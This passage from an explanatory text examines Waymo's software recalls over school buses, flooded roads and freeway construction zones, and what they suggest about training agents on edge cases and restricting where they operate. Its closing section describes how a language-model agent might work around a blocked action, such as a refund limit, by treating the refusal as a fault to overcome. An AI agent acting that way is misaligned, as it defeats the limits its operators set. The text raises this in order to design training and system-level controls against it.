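The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The recall formally recorded the defect and its remedy, but no car had to go to a workshop because all of them already had the new software. In a statement carried by Michigan Public (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

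In December, Waymo and the district also held a session to collect data on the buses. By mid-January 2026, the district's count of violations had risen to 24, the latest on 12 January. In The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, a Waymo spokesperson said that the joint data collection had covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that the company was reviewing the results, and claimed "material improvement" since the software update.

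On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three quarters of the cars the company owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

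### One special case overrides another

Waymo attributed the problem to a conflict with its handling of another special case. The company had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car stopped for a school bus, the software could therefore classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the path.

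Waymo reports that this handling had existed for some time without causing the problem, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025. The release, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle.

The handling of one special case contributed to failure in another, but only after a more general update. A car that yields to a moving school bus both keeps out of the bus's way and waits until the children are safe. When the bus has its stop arm out, these two goals can require different actions. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying put for a school bus with active signals.

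A developer who had tested the cars thoroughly around school buses in July might have found nothing wrong. Developers therefore need to repeat edge-case tests after every major change, even one unrelated to those cases. The online shop could have a similar problem if it trained its agent to rush replacements for customers with a deadline. If a later update made the agent treat more messages as urgent, the agent might start skipping the check on whether a customer is entitled to a replacement.

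Waymo's report doesn't specify whether the handling of priority vehicles was a written rule, learned behaviour or both. The case is good evidence that special cases can interfere with each other, but weaker evidence that adding them through training data causes such interference.

### Did the fix work?

NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and it could have worked even though most incidents came after it. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before Waymo finished the update and 20 afterwards. If the 20 were spread over eight months of school, the rate fell from 5 a month to 2.5. If they all happened in the four months to mid-March, the rate stayed at 5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so "most" could mean 51% or 95%. School districts and journalists were also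 watching Waymo's cars more closely after October 2025, which could have raised the count even if the cars drove no differently.

Austin's figures are also inconclusive. The district added five violations to its count in the eight weeks or so after its November letter. If schools were open for about five of those weeks, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have meant seven or eight violations. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer about one time in four by chance, so the figures are consistent with a moderate improvement or with none.

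A better measure would be the failure rate r(*z*) for this situation, the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drives on. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at each incident. If the encounters were broken down by date or software version, investigators could compare the failure rates before and after the fix. Waymo's answers are not public. The 19 violations in Austin before the November letter would mean a failure rate of 1.9% if Waymo's cars had encountered 1,000 stopped buses there by then, or about 0.04% if they had encountered 50,000.

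The lack of citations since March is fairly good evidence of improvement, provided that Waymo's statement is accurate and the districts kept issuing citations as before. Excluding the summer holidays, the period covers about five months of school. At one violation a week, Austin alone would have had about 20. However, some violations never lead to a citation. Waymo found the earliest incident it linked to the fault, which occurred on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The improvement could also be due to changes Waymo made after November, in which case the original fix might still have been inadequate.

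Waymo also told The Independent that its cars have "12x fewer" crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. The cars could achieve that average and still handle stopped school buses badly, because encounters with stopped buses are only a small part of their driving.

Waymo has not disclosed whether it used the data it collected with the district for training. Recordings of light patterns could help a car recognise that a bus's signals are active, but they would not help a car that recognises the signals and drives on to get out of the way. Waymo also updated every affected car within two weeks, so there is no comparison group like those in the driving experiments described earlier.

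### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violation on 12 January may have been unrelated to the fault that Waymo fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, but the worker answered no and the car drove past.

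The car stopped and requested remote help, which is what a developer would usually want from an uncertain agent. More training on school buses might have made the request unnecessary. A clearer video feed or better training for remote workers might also have prevented the violation. NHTSA asked Waymo about remote workers' role in other incidents too, so some of the later violations may have had a similar cause.

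Five other passenger vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it. A driving model that learned by copying most of the drivers on this street would learn to pass a stopped school bus. Developers who collect rare scenes from ordinary traffic therefore have to check whether the drivers behaved correctly.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

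In 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls for unusual road conditions. In both cases, it restricted where its cars could drive before it had a software fix.

| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a bus's signals were still active | New software |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive |
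| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | Limits on freeway driving |

The flooding recall followed an incident on 20 April. A car without passengers reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. More pictures of floods would probably not have helped, because the car had detected the danger but needed to respond to it differently.

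That same day, the company began using weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) states that a permanent remedy was still in development three weeks later.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes repeated failures around construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. Despite these measures, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May.

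A conflict between special cases was again part of the cause. Waymo found that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An agent that has learned to handle each hazard separately may still choose poorly when it meets two at once.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It had offered freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. The company said at the time that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). If that rate held from 11 April to 18 May, its cars passed through construction zones about 380,000 times, with 13 known failures on freeways, or about one per 29,000 passes.

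The failure rate on freeways may have been much higher than that average, because the 10,000 daily encounters probably include many simple roadworks on city streets. The failures were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same layout of cones, whereas human drivers vary more. One unusual site can therefore cause many failures before anyone notices.

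### Restricting operation instead of widening training

Training on edge cases is meant to lower r(*z*), the failure rate in a difficult situation *z*. Restricting where or when an agent operates lowers p(*z*), how often it encounters that situation. Suppose a car meets deep water on one trip in 10,000 and drives into it half the time, which makes five failures in 100,000 trips. Restrictions that prevent 90% of these encounters would reduce that to 0.5 failures. Training alone would have to cut the failure rate in deep water from 50% to 5% to achieve the same reduction.

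Restrictions can also take effect much faster than training. Waymo changed where its cars could drive on the day of the flooding incident, whereas training on floods requires a developer to collect or simulate examples and then test the result. Developers can also restrict a car without knowing why it failed. Waymo limited freeway driving on 19 May because it had not yet found the causes.

But a restriction works only if something other than the agent can predict where the difficult situation will arise. Forecasts and maps can identify roads that are likely to flood, and highway agencies plan many closures in advance, but these sources can't predict a burst water main or an emergency lane closure. School buses are fairly predictable because they run at set times, so Austin could name the hours it wanted free of Waymo's cars. Those hours totaled more than eight a day and included the morning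 and evening rush. The restriction would have been expensive, and Waymo chose to rely on its software instead.

Restrictions can also shift risks. A car that stays off freeways spends more time on city streets, where it encounters more pedestrians and school buses. It doesn't record the conditions it avoids, so the developer has fewer real examples to train on and must rely more on simulators or test drivers.

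A developer can combine the two approaches by restricting the agent first and lifting the restriction once new software has passed its tests. Waymo roughly followed this order with construction zones. On 16 June it began installing software that recognised the zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It started to resume freeway service on 25 June, more than five weeks after the restriction began. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the freeway restriction as the interim measure and the software as the planned remedy.

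Waymo again suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets in November 2026, after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). The incidents may not have involved construction zones, so the suspension doesn't prove that the June software failed. It does show that the company readily went back to restricting operation after its cars were involved in incidents.

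The online shop could restrict its agent in similar ways. It could block refunds whenever the order database is returning errors, or send every refund above a certain amount to a person. The agent would be less useful in those cases, but the shop wouldn't have to anticipate every way a database can fail.

### When an agent works around the restriction

A car can't easily choose a freeway that its map excludes, but a language-model agent with general tools may find another way to do what it has been told not to do. Some training on faults could make such workarounds more likely, because a blocked action can look like a broken tool to an agent, and fault training usually rewards finding another way to finish the task. Of the agents described earlier, the one that Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained improved mainly by giving up less often, and the one that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained received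 no reward for handing an impossible task to a person. Such an agent might learn to treat every refusal as a fault to overcome, although this side effect is plausible but not established.

A developer could reduce the risk by including cases in which stopping is correct and earns full reward. In the shop, the payment system might time out during one task, and the agent should check whether the refund went through before trying again. In a nearly identical task, the system might refuse the refund because it exceeds the agent's limit, and the agent should refer the customer to the manager. These are distinguishing cases because an agent that keeps trying until the refund goes through may pass the first task but will fail the second.

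The shop should also enforce the limit in the payment system itself, since an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Refused attempts would then appear in the payment log, where the shop could find them quickly.
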